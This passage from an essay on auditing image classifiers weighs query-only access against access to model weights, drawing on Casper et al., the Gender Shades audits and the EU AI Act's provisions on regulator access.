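Comparing DEXTER, which uses the classifier's weights, with UNBOX, which doesn't, gives a rough idea of how much money access to the weights saves. For 1,000 classes, DEXTER would take 500 GPU-hours and UNBOX up to 8,300, a difference of up to about $23,000 at the assumed price. The difference is smaller if UNBOX usually stops early.

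The auditor can also ask for less than full access. The company can easily provide class names and unrounded probabilities, which make most of the methods in the table easier to use. A hundred training photographs per class would let a person notice within minutes that nearly every snorkel is in the sea. The company could also add an API call that returns the gradient for a picture. One call would replace the half a million queries above, and the weights would stay on the company's servers.

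*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than queries, which are mostly all they have had for leading AI systems. In its view, queries are badly suited to building an understanding that holds for new inputs, don't let auditors study parts of a system separately, and can produce misleading results. Explanations made from queries are often unreliable and give developers little help in fixing faults. With weights, activations and gradients, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, examine the internal mechanism and retrain the system to see what it can do.

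Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, code, training data and the company's own test results. To protect trade secrets, they suggest secure rooms on the company's premises, legal duties of confidentiality, and interfaces that run an auditor's calculations without revealing the weights. They conclude that auditors should always state what access they had.

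Much of this applies to image classifiers. Queries can't reliably find a cryptographically hidden backdoor, and the pixel search shows how much harder the search is without gradients. The argument from retraining is weaker, because a classifier with a fixed list of classes has much less room for hidden abilities than a language model. Outside-the-box access may be the most valuable kind for auditing classifiers, because spurious cues usually come from the training photographs.

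The best argument for query-only auditing is its record. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru sent 1,270 photographs of faces to three commercial services that classify gender. The services were wrong on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. At today's AWS price, the queries would cost less than $4. Most of the effort went into collecting and labelling the faces, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin types. In a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had released new versions and that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points.

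Neither study needed the companies' permission. An auditor who asks for weights does need it, and the company can refuse, set conditions or choose a friendlier auditor. Queries also test the service that customers use, including any filters around the network, while the weights an auditor receives might belong to a different version.

The usual workaround is to train a copy of the classifier and explain the copy instead. Rawal and colleagues show that different copies can give different explanations, so a company could dispute the finding.

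Whether queries are enough depends on what the auditor wants to claim. *Gender Shades* established a serious fault with queries alone, and access to the weights wouldn't have made the error rates any more certain. Queries provide much weaker evidence that a classifier has no serious fault, so an auditor asked to certify this should request more access or decline.

### What the EU AI Act adds

European law gives regulators some power to demand access, but mostly to general-purpose AI models rather than image classifiers. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has requested isn't enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, or when it is investigating systemic risks. The Commission can request access through an API or by other technical means, including the source code. It can also appoint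 independent experts to do the evaluation and fine a provider that refuses access.

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Neither a classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 fixed classes nor one that looks for collapsed lungs fits that definition. Article 92 therefore doesn't cover most image classifiers, though it could cover a large model for which classifying pictures is one of many tasks, such as the one Rawal and colleagues used to sort cats from dogs.

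Some classifiers, such as those for certain medical and biometric uses, instead fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Once those rules apply to a system, Article 74 gives national market surveillance authorities access to its documentation and its training, validation and testing data. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other ways of checking have proved insufficient. An independent auditor has none of these powers and needs the company's consent or an appointment by a regulator to do more than query the classifier.
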